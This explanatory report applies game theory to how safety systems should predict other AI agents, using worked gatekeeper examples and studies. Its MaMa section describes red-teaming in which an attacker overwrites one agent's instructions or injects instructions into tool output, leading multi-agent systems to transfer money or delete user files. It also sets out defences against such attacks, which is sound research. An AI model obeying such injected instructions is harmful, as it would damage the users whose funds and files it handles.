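# How Conservatively AI Safety Systems Should Model Other AI Agents

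## The problem: how a safety system should predict other agents

AI agents are computer programs that choose and carry out actions toward a goal with little human direction. Most recent ones run on large language models. Agents interact more often as companies deploy more of them, for instance when they edit the same software or negotiate over the same goods. A safety system is an AI system or automated policy that must keep an operation within safe limits while dealing with other agents. Its counterpart is the other AI agent whose behaviour it must predict.

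The safety system can plan cautiously, for the most harmful thing the counterpart could do, or it can plan for what the counterpart will probably do. The second approach tends to give a better result if the forecast is right and a worse one if it is wrong.

Computer scientists faced this choice early, in programs for chess and similar games. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes the dominant method as choosing moves against a "worst-case, foolproof opponent". Researchers then noticed that real players have biases and limited computing time, and that a program that accounted for these limits could do better than one that assumed perfect play. But most settings where AI agents now interact lack the fixed rules and clear loser of chess.

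In a shared codebase, a coding agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project can merge into the common code. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, counted 33,596 agent-written pull requests in 2,807 projects and found that 79.4% of them were open at the same time as another one in the same project. They then tried to merge a sample of these overlapping pairs. The standard version-control tool could not combine 19.8% of the pairs written by a single agent product and 41.7% of the pairs written by two different products. In roughly a quarter of these conflicts, one pull request changed a file that the other deleted.

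The gap between products is less certain than those two rates suggest. In a follow-up comparison of pairs from the same 60 projects, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) found rates of 28.3% and 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The paper does not claim that mixing vendors causes conflicts.

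The follow-up also measures how much prediction helps. A safety system could prevent agents from changing the same file at once by deciding when each agent may start. If it doesn't know which files an agent will touch, the sure method is to let the agents work one at a time. When Subramanian and colleagues replayed the histories of 97 projects under that rule, it removed every overlap but lengthened the total working time by a median of 167.3%. A scheduler with perfect foresight also removed every overlap, but added only 33.4% to the working time. A trained predictor, using only information available at the start of each task, removed a median of 91.7% of the overlaps and added 65.0%. Most of the time added by the one-at-a-time rule therefore came from not knowing what the other agents would do. The replay held the agents' behaviour fixed, so it cannot show how they would react to the scheduling.

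Prediction is not always necessary. A test merge in the same data took a median of 0.02 seconds, and Subramanian and colleagues recommend checking everything and discarding the predictor when checking is that fast. The hard cases are the ones where the safety system cannot check everything.

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let Claude agents trade the belongings of 69 of its employees for a week. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human approved any of them. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some participants its strongest model of the time, Opus 4.5, and others a much smaller one, Haiku 4.5. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those averages cover different goods. A more trustworthy comparison, using the same items, found a smaller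 effect. Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12. The participants did not notice the difference and rated the Haiku deals as fair as the Opus deals, to within a hundredth of a point on a seven-point scale.

To keep a purchasing agent's spending within limits in such a market, a safety system would need to estimate how well the seller bargains, because it could not wait for the owner to complain.

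### What the prediction can get wrong

Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the observed interaction history and returns a prediction, which may be about the agent's next action, goals or beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi had already written in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) that players in such games may be unsure of one another's payoffs, of the strategies open to one another, and of how much the others know. A safety system can likewise be wrong about another agent's goals, abilities and knowledge.

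A counterpart's goals are the outcomes it acts to bring about. An agent that deletes a file may be tidying up or sabotaging the project. The deletion looks the same in both cases, but the right response depends on which goal the agent has.

A counterpart's ability includes both the actions open to it and how well it chooses among them, and is hard to put on a single scale. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al.) calls an agent bounded when limits on its information, architecture, resources or available actions keep it from attaining its goals perfectly. The paper gives the example of two chess players, one that looks up positions in a stored table and one that searches ahead from the current position. More memory and data improve the first player, but only the second benefits from more thinking time. A safety system that had watched both under a short time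 limit might rate them equal, and would then badly underestimate the second once the limit was lifted.

Knowledge is the easiest of these to overlook. One buyer's agent in Project Deal began its search for a bicycle by announcing that it could spend up to $100. A seller who knows this needs less skill to get a good price, and a forecast based on skill alone would miss this advantage. The counterpart may also know something about the safety system, including how the system expects it to behave.

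That last possibility starts a regress, which Harsanyi described for two players who do not know each other's payoffs. Player 1's choice depends on what it expects player 2's payoffs to be, but also on what it thinks player 2 expects player 1's payoffs to be, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by imagining a lottery before the game. Chance draws every player's characteristics, including how much each knows about the others, from a probability distribution that all the players know, and each player sees only its own draw. This single distribution replaces the endless series of beliefs. However, someone has to specify the distribution, and for a newly released AI agent there may be very little to base it on.

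A safety system may also be too suspicious of another agent's goals but not cautious enough about its abilities, so the two kinds of caution may need to be adjusted separately.

### The basic terms of game theory

*Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines a game by its players, the actions available to each player, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player prefers an outcome. It need not be money, and a player may prefer outcomes that are good for others.

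A player may pick one action for certain or choose at random. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the player's actions, and its expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by probability. Randomising helps in Matching Pennies, where two players each show a coin and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads loses every round to an opponent who notices.

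A best response is the action that pays most, given what the other side is expected to do. The same definition extends to mixed strategies. Write sᵢ for player i's strategy, s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else and uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. In the notation of the textbook chapter *Games in Normal Form* (2008), a strategy sᵢ* is a best response to s₋ᵢ if

uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every strategy sᵢ.

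Predicting s₋ᵢ is attractive because a player who knew it would only have to pick the option with the highest expected payoff. But prediction is also dangerous, because a best response to the wrong s₋ᵢ carries no guarantee.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by changing only its own. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

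How useful an equilibrium is depends on the kind of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player gains what the other loses, and Nash pointed out that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) stress in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a player who follows an equilibrium strategy in such a game also secures a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. A safety system following such a strategy can therefore manage without predicting its opponent's behavior.

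In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly clash and partly coincide, and the guarantee from the zero-sum case no longer holds. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give an example with two people sharing a network, each of whom can run either correct software that slows down when traffic is heavy or defective software that does not. If both run the correct version, each waits 1 millisecond, and if both run the defective one, each waits 3 milliseconds. If only one runs the defective version, that person waits 0 milliseconds and the other waits 4. Each person waits less by running the defective version, whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both run it, although both would wait less if they both ran the correct one. Hammond and colleagues hold that the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed-motive. If they are right, the zero-sum guarantee will seldom apply directly to a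 safety system's work.

Agents with a common goal and no hostility can still fail to coordinate if their conventions are incompatible. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of an older language model, GPT-3.5, each on a different country's rules for making way for emergency vehicles. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

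### Overcaution and underestimation

Overcaution means losing value or causing conflict by treating a counterpart as more hostile or capable than it is. Underestimation means suffering harm by treating a counterpart as less capable or less deceptive than it is.

The one-at-a-time rule for coding agents is a clear example of overcaution. Subramanian and colleagues found that only 7.38% of 577,045 pairs of pull requests open at the same time had any file in common, so the rule usually makes agents wait for one another when they would not have collided. Overcaution can also create conflict in mixed-motive settings, where a counterpart treated with hostility may respond in kind.

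The trading experiment offers suggestive evidence about underestimation, although Anthropic did not design it to test predictions. Weaker agents lost a few dollars per deal to stronger ones, and nobody on the losing side could tell. Delay from overcaution is easy to measure, but harm from a counterpart that is better than expected may go unnoticed until someone looks for it or it becomes large. An operator who adjusts a safety system based on its visible failures will therefore tend to correct overcaution sooner than underestimation, regardless of which does more harm.

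### A gatekeeper and two servers

A small example shows the trade-off in numbers. A gatekeeper agent protects a payments server and a log server, but it can inspect the traffic to only one at a time. The counterpart attacks one of the servers. If the gatekeeper is inspecting that server's traffic, the attack causes no loss. Otherwise, the loss is 10 for the payments server and 4 for the log server.

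| Gatekeeper's loss | Counterpart attacks payments | Counterpart attacks logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper inspects payments | 0 | 4 |
| Gatekeeper inspects logs | 10 | 0 |

Let c be the probability that the gatekeeper inspects the payments server, so that it inspects the log server with probability 1 − c. An attack on payments gets through only when the gatekeeper is looking at the logs, which gives

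expected loss from an attack on payments = c × 0 + (1 − c) × 10 = 10(1 − c).

An attack on the logs gets through only when the gatekeeper is looking at payments:

expected loss from an attack on the logs = c × 4 + (1 − c) × 0 = 4c.

With c = 0.5 the two losses are 5 and 2. Raising c reduces the first and increases the second, so no value of c is best against both attacks. The gatekeeper's expected loss is the average of these two losses, weighted by how likely each attack is. A prediction of the counterpart supplies those weights.

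All three kinds of error can occur in this game. The counterpart may care more about the logs than their value of 4 suggests, perhaps because they hold evidence of an earlier break-in. It may be unable to attack the payments server, or fail to work out which target is better. It may have watched the gatekeeper long enough to know c. The game is zero-sum only if the attacker gains exactly what the gatekeeper loses, a convenient but often false assumption. The example also leaves out harmless visitors, so overcaution appears only as the extra loss from guarding against an attack that this counterpart would not have made.

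### Four positions

A safety system could assume the worst and play a maximin strategy, which makes its worst possible expected result as good as it can be. It could instead fit a model in which the other agent reasons to a limited depth and makes mistakes, then play the best response to that model. A compromise is to use such a model but cap how much the safety system can lose if the model is wrong. Hyland and colleagues argue for a fourth approach, which relies less on prediction and limits the agents' permissions, capabilities and resources.

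Nobody has settled which of these suits AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists bounded rationality, the study of how agents decide when their reasoning has limits, among the open problems in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. This is part of the research agenda of the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI and its partners launched in 2025. The institute's best guesses about how powerful AI systems will behave combine extrapolation from today's models, Nash equilibria for agents with unlimited computing power, and optimal strategies for agents with limited computing power. It asks whether behavioural economics or another field would predict meaningfully different behaviour.

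A related item in UK AISI's agenda concerns actions that nobody has anticipated. In economics, Carroll (2015) showed that, under certain assumptions, the best contract for an employer who does not know everything an agent can do is one in which pay rises linearly with output. One of those assumptions is that the agent has no action, such as sabotage, that could severely harm the employer. UK AISI does not want to assume this about AI agents, and it asks what arrangement would be best without that assumption, when reducing the chance of harm makes the system less useful.

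## The case for assuming the worst

A safety system that plans for the worst another agent could do doesn't need to forecast that agent's behaviour, so it needs no data on it. This is useful when the agent is too new to have been observed for long, or when it may be deceptive. A month of good behaviour can improve the forecast for an agent, but it doesn't change what the agent is able to do next. Supporters of worst-case planning add that its guarantee holds whatever the agent does, because the plan already allows for every behaviour.

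The method also requires little information or computation. A player looking for a Nash equilibrium must know the other players' payoffs, whereas a maximin player needs to know only its own, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*. Standard software can efficiently find a maximin strategy in any finite two-player game, but nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding Nash equilibria in general.

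People assume the worst for several reasons, and the essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people often confuse these reasons. One planner may expect a real enemy, while another may only want a problem simple enough to solve. A reader commented on the essay that the worst case is often far easier to think about than realistic cases. A guarantee proved under a worst-case assumption still holds if the assumption was made for simplicity, but it is not evidence that the worst case is likely.

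### The maximin strategy and the minimax theorem

Game theorists call the worst expected result of a maximin strategy the player's security level, vᵢ:

vᵢ = max over sᵢ of ( min over s₋ᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ).

The formula works from the inside out. For each strategy sᵢ, it finds the behaviour of the others that leaves the player worst off. It then selects the sᵢ for which this worst result is best.

For the gatekeeper, which inspects the payments server with probability c, the worst case is the larger of its two expected losses, 10(1 − c) and 4c. The first falls as c rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

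10(1 − c) = 4c, so c = 10/14 = 5/7.

The gatekeeper should inspect payments five times in seven, at random. Its expected loss is then 20/7, or about 2.86, whatever the attacker does. If it always inspected payments, it could lose 4 every time.

The attacker can do the same calculation. Suppose it attacks payments with probability a. The gatekeeper expects to lose 4(1 − a) by inspecting payments and 10a by inspecting the logs, and will choose the smaller. The attacker makes the smaller loss as large as possible by setting the two equal, which gives a = 2/7 and again a loss of 20/7. The attacker mostly targets the logs, the less valuable server, because the gatekeeper mostly inspects payments.

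So the gatekeeper can hold the loss down to 2.86 and the attacker can force it up to 2.86. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two figures always match in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. His minimax theorem says that

max over s₁ of ( min over s₂ of u₁(s₁, s₂) ) = min over s₂ of ( max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂) ).

The left side is the most that player 1 can guarantee itself, and the right side is the lowest payoff player 2 can hold it to. The equality depends on mixed strategies. If neither side could randomise, the gatekeeper could guarantee only that it would lose no more than 4, while the attacker could not guarantee causing any loss, since the gatekeeper might be inspecting the server the attacker chose.

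*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that when sophisticated players meet repeatedly, a player getting less than the value of the game should switch to a strategy that guarantees it, and a player getting more should expect the opponent to switch. In these games, therefore, a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each side maximizes its own worst-case payoff. A cautious player gives up nothing against a fully capable enemy but can give up something against a weaker one. For example, a gatekeeper using c = 5/7 still loses 2.86 on average to an attacker who always targets payments, although it could stop that attacker completely if it knew the attacker's strategy.

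### When the attacker watches first

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. Conitzer gives an example in which being observed helps the player who commits. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 goes down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

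If both players choose at once, player 1 goes up, because up gives it a higher payoff whatever player 2 does. Player 2 expects this and goes left, so player 1 gets 1. If player 1 can commit to going down, player 2 goes right and player 1 gets 2. Player 1 does better still if it commits to going up with 49% probability and down with 51%. Player 2 still gets slightly more on average from right than from left, so it goes right, and player 1's expected payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49.

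In a two-player zero-sum game, committing to the best mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts. An attacker would gain nothing from learning that c = 5/7, whether the gatekeeper published it or the attacker inferred it from months of watching. But the gatekeeper must still hide which server it is inspecting at any given moment. An attacker who could see that would attack the other server, and the gatekeeper's best option would then be to watch payments all the time and lose 4.

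Security planners adopted these games because guards work in public every day. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two of the main applications. ARMOR schedules road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS assigns armed US air marshals to flights. Both randomize the schedule on the assumption that the attacker has studied the probabilities and will pick the best target in response. The usual justification, according to *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), is that a defender can build a reputation for a particular mixed strategy, which works only if the attacker observes the defender over time before acting.

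Some attackers won't watch the defender's patrols before striking, because surveillance is expensive or the officers are under cover. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a large class of security games, the defender can use the same strategy either way. If any patrol that can guard a group of targets can also guard just some of them, and the attacker can strike only one target, every strategy that is optimal for the defender to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy for the defender. The result often fails when an attacker can strike several targets at once, as an AI agent running many copies of itself might well do.

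A Stackelberg attacker has the best possible knowledge of the defence and responds to it perfectly. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) notes that classical security games assume perfectly rational players. But the attacker still pursues its own payoffs, and unless the game is zero-sum, the defender has to estimate them. The model makes cautious assumptions about the attacker's ability and knowledge, but a specific assumption about its goals.

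### The worst case within a stated set

The maximin formula takes its minimum over a list of behaviours that somebody wrote down. Security researchers call their version of this list a threat model. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) sets one out for a system in which a manager agent gives several agents the same subtask and selects one of their answers. The attacker wants the final solution to be wrong. It controls some of the agents and can coordinate them and make them return any answer. In the most severe version, it also knows what all the honest agents answered. Wang and colleagues think this version may seldom apply in practice but use it to estimate an upper bound on the threat.

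Their selection rule favours the answer that most resembles a large enough group of the others. It comes with a proof that, with high probability, the selected answer will be close to the correct one if at most f of the m agents are malicious. The permitted gap is proportional to C², where

C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2) / (m − 2f − 1)).

With ten agents, C² is about 10 if two are malicious and 25 if four are. If five are, the number under the square root is negative and there is no guarantee. The proof also assumes that honest agents usually answer almost correctly. Within these limits the attacker can do anything, but someone still had to choose f, the number of malicious agents to assume.

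The gatekeeper example shows how much such choices matter. Suppose there is also a backup server, where a successful attack causes a loss of 20, and the planner forgot to list it. The guaranteed maximum loss of 2.86 no longer holds, because every attack on the backup causes a loss of 20. If the planner adds the backup and the gatekeeper can inspect it, the maximin strategy is to inspect the backup two-thirds of the time, payments one-third of the time and the logs never, for a worst-case loss of 6.67. But if the attacker could never have reached the backup, this caution has raised the expected loss from an attack on payments from 2.86 to 6.67.

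A list can also be too broad to be useful. If no inspection could stop an attack on the backup, the worst case would be a loss of 20 for every value of c, so the maximin rule would rank all values equally. Carroll's guarantee for linear pay avoids this problem only because it leaves out sabotage.

### MaMa: searching for the worst attack

Nobody can calculate the worst case for a group of language-model agents as one can for two servers, so *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) searches for it instead. It describes a system by its agents, the tools they can use, and a graph of which agents can talk to each other. The attacker may pick a fixed number of agents, usually one, and overwrite their instructions, but cannot change the tools or the graph. A post about the method, also titled *MaMa* (2026), calls this a strong but intentional assumption, because a system that is safe under it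 is likely to withstand weaker attacks and accidental failures too.

The method is a Stackelberg game between two language models. A designer, the Meta-Agent, commits to a system, and an attacker, the Meta-Adversary, looks for the most harmful response. The designer tries to maximise

quality without an attack + η × safety under the strongest attack,

where η is the weight on safety, set to 1 in the experiments. In each round the attacker tries 25 attacks, using the five most damaging so far as guidance. The designer then sees the top five and changes the system to resist them, for example by adding an agent that filters the instructions of a vulnerable planner. After 25 rounds, the program keeps the system with the best combined score.

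Other language models rated safety from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest, and their ratings agreed well with human ratings of 50 sample runs. The scores below are averages over the five least safe runs or the five strongest attacks. The original systems already had common safeguards, such as limiting each agent's access to tools.

| Task | Original system, no attack | Original system, attacked | MaMa system, attacked |
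|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

A single hostile agent could make the original systems transfer large sums of money or delete all of a user's files. The redesigned systems often required one agent to order an action, another to draft it and a third to approve it. Without an attack, their output was about as good as that of systems designed for quality alone.

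These are defences against the strongest attacks that one model found in 25 tries, and much stronger attacks may exist. The choice of attacking model made a large difference. When Nöther and colleagues compared candidate attackers on travel planning, the model they chose, Qwen3 32B, lowered the safety score to 2.4, while the smaller Mistral 7B lowered it only to 4.84. If they had relied on Mistral, they would have thought the system almost safe. A stronger attacker than Qwen3 might likewise reveal weaknesses in the finished designs, although the designs held up about as well against Gemma 3, which had done slightly more damage in the comparison.

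Tests by Nöther and colleagues mostly supported the claim that safety carries over to weaker attacks. They used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's output. Compared with the original safeguards, MaMa cut the attacks' success rate from 21% to under 1% in travel planning and from 46% to 24% for the personal assistant. In code generation, the rate barely changed, staying at about 10%, and a simple instruction to treat marked text as data worked better.

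Planning for one hostile agent also gave some protection against more. Most of the designs stayed safe with up to three hostile agents, but safety fell steeply once the attacker controlled more than half of the system. Nöther and colleagues conclude that designing for more hostile agents makes systems safer but somewhat lower in quality. Their figures only partly support this. Planning for three hostile agents instead of one lowered quality on all four tasks, with the largest drop, from 3.4 to 1.5, for the personal assistant. Safety rose slightly on two tasks and fell on the other two, including a drop from 4.6 to 4.0 in code generation. A wider set of threats is harder to design for, and the search may have been too short to find designs that handle it.

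### Outside zero-sum games

MaMa's attacker wants only to cause harm. Most other agents have different goals, and when they do, maximin and Nash equilibrium can lead to different strategies. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) attributes this difference to the maximin player's assumption that the other players will try to minimise its payoff even when doing so is bad for them.

Ganzfried uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for a one-lane bridge. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses, and if both go straight, each loses 10. In the one equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each swerves 90% of the time. A maximin driver always swerves, to guard against an opponent who would go straight even into a certain crash. In games with more than two players, a maximin player also treats all the others as a single coalition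 against it, even if they are hostile to one another.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example closer to a safety system's work. A defender has one guard for two targets. If target 1 is attacked, the defender loses nothing with the guard there and 1 without. If target 2 is attacked, it loses 2 with the guard there and 3 without. A defender following maximin guards target 2, so that it can lose no more than 2. But this attacker gains at least 2 from target 1 and at most 1 from target 2, so it always attacks target 1. The defender therefore loses 1, and would have lost nothing if it had guarded target 1.

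That argument depends on knowing the attacker's payoffs. Ganzfried points out that an opponent who looks irrational may value the outcomes differently than the defender supposes. If this attacker turned out to prefer target 2, the defender would lose 3 with the guard at target 1 and 2 with the guard in the maximin position. Compared with guarding target 1, maximin increases the loss by 1 if the defender is right about the attacker and reduces it by 1 if the defender is wrong. The defender could well be wrong about an AI agent whose goals nobody has been able to check.

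An equilibrium strategy may also sacrifice safety without raising the expected payoff. Hargreaves Heap and Seven discuss a two-player game, first studied by Harsanyi, in which player 1's expected payoff in the only equilibrium is 1.5. Player 1's maximin strategy yields the same 1.5 whatever player 2 does, while its equilibrium strategy can yield as little as 0.4 if player 2 departs from the equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, players who aim for different ones can both end up below their security levels.

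Two maximin players sometimes do better against each other than two equilibrium players would. Hargreaves Heap and Seven studied how often this happens in symmetric games where each player has three actions and does not randomise. They found that neither approach did better on balance.

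## The case for modelling limited reasoning

The maximin gatekeeper loses 2.86 on average whoever attacks it, even if the attacker picks a server by tossing a coin. Against the coin-tosser it could do better. Each server is then the target half the time, so the expected loss is

0.5 × 10(1 − c) + 0.5 × 4c = 5 − 3c,

and the gatekeeper should set c = 1. By always inspecting payments it loses 2 on average, 30% less than with the maximin strategy. The risk is that the attacker switches to the log server, which would raise the loss to 4.

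Few attackers choose at random, but every real one has limited time, memory and computing power. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, apply such limits to the endless regress of beliefs about beliefs that Harsanyi described. A player with limited processing power has to stop somewhere in that regress, and the stopping point affects which mistakes the player makes. Defenders who ignore these patterns waste effort on attacks that will not come. Sanjab and Saad (2016), in *On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, note that even automated attackers may choose badly when the calculation is heavy and time is short.

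A systematic error can be worth much more to a defender than a random one. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, consider attackers with an anchoring bias, who perceive probabilities as closer to equal than they are. When there are two options, an attacker with a bias of strength δ perceives c as

c′ = (1 − δ)c + δ/2.

Suppose δ = 0.5 and the gatekeeper inspects payments 92% of the time. The attacker perceives this rate as 71%, just under the 5/7 (about 71.4%) at which it would switch to the logs, so it keeps attacking payments and fails 92% of the time. The gatekeeper's expected loss is 0.8. But the gatekeeper has to know the bias quite precisely. If δ were 0.4, the attacker would perceive the rate as 75% and attack the logs, and the expected loss would be 3.68.

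### Level-k reasoning

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, gave groups of 15 to 18 people a game that makes depth of reasoning visible. Each person picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to p times the average, where p is a fraction that everyone knows. If p is below 1, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and so picks 50p. A player who expects the others to think of that picks 50p², and n steps of this reasoning lead to

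50pⁿ.

With p = 1/2 the average first choice was 27, and with p = 2/3 it was 37. In both versions, almost half of the choices were close to one or two steps of reasoning, and only 6% to 10% were at three steps or more. Nobody chose 0. A perfect strategist would have chosen 0 and done badly, because the best choice given the others' choices was about 13.5 in the first version and 25 in the second, both close to two steps.

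A level-k model applies the same idea to any game. A level-0 player does not reason about others, and in the simplest version it chooses at random. For every higher level,

sᵢ(k) = a best response to s₋ᵢ(k − 1),

where sᵢ(k) is the strategy of player i at level k. The parameter k is the number of steps of reasoning. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players Models of Other Players*, developed a related theory for games with three actions per player. It has five types of boundedly rational player, who differ in their model of the other players and in how well they can find the best choice given that model. According to Nagel, an earlier version of this work found that people mostly reasoned one or two steps deep or played an equilibrium strategy.

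In the two-server game, a level-0 attacker and a level-0 gatekeeper each pick a server at random. A level-1 attacker expects the gatekeeper to inspect each server half the time, so it attacks payments, where its expected damage is 5, compared with 2 for the logs. A level-1 gatekeeper expects random attacks and inspects payments. A level-2 attacker expects this and attacks the logs. Each higher level likewise responds to the opponent one level below it.

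| Level | Attacker attacks | Gatekeeper inspects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | either, at random | either, at random |
| 1 | payments | payments |
| 2 | logs | payments |
| 3 | logs | logs |
| 4 | payments | logs |
| 5 | payments | payments |

From level 5 the pattern repeats every four levels and never settles, because the game has no equilibrium without randomising. A gatekeeper exactly one level above an attacker at level 1 or higher stops every attack, but one that misjudges the attacker's level can do much worse than the maximin gatekeeper. A level-3 gatekeeper, expecting a level-2 attacker, inspects the logs and loses 10 to a level-1 attacker, who targets payments. A level-2 gatekeeper, expecting a level-1 attacker, loses only 4 to a level-2 attacker. In these two cases, the gatekeeper loses more by overestimating the attacker's sophistication than by underestimating it.

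### Cognitive hierarchy

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, object that the level-k assumption about beliefs becomes less realistic as k rises. A level-5 player believes that everyone else is at level 4, although most people reason less deeply than that. In their cognitive hierarchy model, each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players who reason k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

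f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. A k-step player knows the relative sizes of the groups below it but doesn't realise that anyone reasons as deeply as it does. It therefore believes that the share of h-step players is

gₖ(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)) for h below k, and 0 otherwise.

With τ = 1.5, about 22% of players choose at random, 33% reason one step, 25% two steps, 13% three steps, and the remaining 7% more than three.

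If the attackers and gatekeepers in the two-server game both follow this model with τ = 1.5, attackers who reason one step attack payments, and those who reason further attack the logs because they expect most gatekeepers to inspect payments. Payments receives about 45% of the attacks, including half of those by random attackers. A safety system that uses this forecast should always inspect payments, and would expect to lose about 0.55 × 4 = 2.2.

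That advice depends on the value of τ. As τ rises, there are fewer random and one-step attackers, and the share of attacks on payments falls. When τ passes about 2.3, that share drops below 2/7 and the best response becomes always inspecting the logs. A gatekeeper that did this would lose 10 every time an attacker of the first kind attacked payments.

### How deeply people reason

Researchers usually fit τ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the value that makes the observed choices most probable. Camerer and colleagues did this separately for 60 games and found a median estimate of 1.55, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.98 and 2.21. They suggest 1.5 as a default for predicting behaviour in new games.

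Estimates of reasoning depth differ between groups and with the stakes. In guessing games, Camerer and colleagues estimated τ at 1.0 for chief executives, 1.1 for 80-year-olds, 1.6 for American high-school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. The two-server advice reverses within this human range. In one version of the game, the estimate roughly doubled when the prize rose from $1 to $4 per period. A depth estimate therefore describes a player in a particular situation, and a player with more skill or more to gain may reason further.

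Practice can also make people seem to reason more deeply than they do. Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the results after each one. By the fourth round with p = 1/2, more than half of the choices were below 1, close to the equilibrium. But when Nagel measured each choice from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth was still two steps. People had moved their starting point, and they adjusted their next choice in the direction that would have worked better in the previous round. A safety system that saw a counterpart approach equilibrium play could easily mistake this learning for deep reasoning, and might then misjudge what the counterpart would do in an unfamiliar game.

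To measure how useful such forecasts are to someone who has to act on them, Camerer and colleagues calculated what a player would have earned by best-responding to the cognitive hierarchy model's prediction of how the experimental subjects would play. They fitted τ on four sets of experiments and tested it on the fifth. They compared the results with the most a player could have earned, which was the earnings of a clairvoyant player who knew the actual frequencies of the other players' choices. In one set, subjects earned 586 and the clairvoyant would have earned 664. A player using the cognitive hierarchy's prediction would have gained 55 of the 78 points available, and one using the equilibrium prediction would have gained 30. Over the five sets, the player would have made between 17% and 71% of the possible gain with the hierarchy and between −4% and 39% with equilibrium.

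One of the games in these data is zero-sum, the kind in which a maximin strategy looks strongest. The table shows the row player's payoffs, and the column player's payoffs are the negatives of these.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Middle | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Bottom two-thirds of the time, the column player chooses Right two-thirds of the time, and the row player loses an average of 1/3 of a point per round. The people in the column role actually chose Right 83% of the time, presumably because Right could never lose them points, and the hierarchy predicted 84%. A row player who believed that prediction would always choose Bottom and would lose 0.17 points per round against these people, about half the 0.33 that the equilibrium strategy would lose. If the column players had noticed and stopped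 choosing Right, always choosing Bottom would have lost 1 point per round.

The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* covers a wider range of studies and also finds that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models often predict people's initial responses to a game better than equilibrium does. Three of Stahl and Wilson's games are exceptions. In these, many people played the equilibrium strategy, which no number of steps in the hierarchy leads to, and the best-fitting τ was 0. Camerer and colleagues excluded these games when they estimated a common τ for Stahl and Wilson's data. All of this evidence concerns people, who had no particular reason to hide how well they could play.

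### Quantal response

Level-k players and all but the random players in the cognitive hierarchy carry out their plans perfectly. Their only failing is a wrong belief about others. A quantal response model allows for errors in the choice itself. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought it into game theory from statistical models of individual choice. In the most common version, logit quantal response, the probability that player i chooses action j is

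πᵢⱼ = exp(λuᵢⱼ) / (sum of exp(λuᵢₖ) over all of player i's actions k),

where uᵢⱼ is the action's expected payoff and λ is the precision. When λ = 0, every action is equally likely. As λ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the best one.

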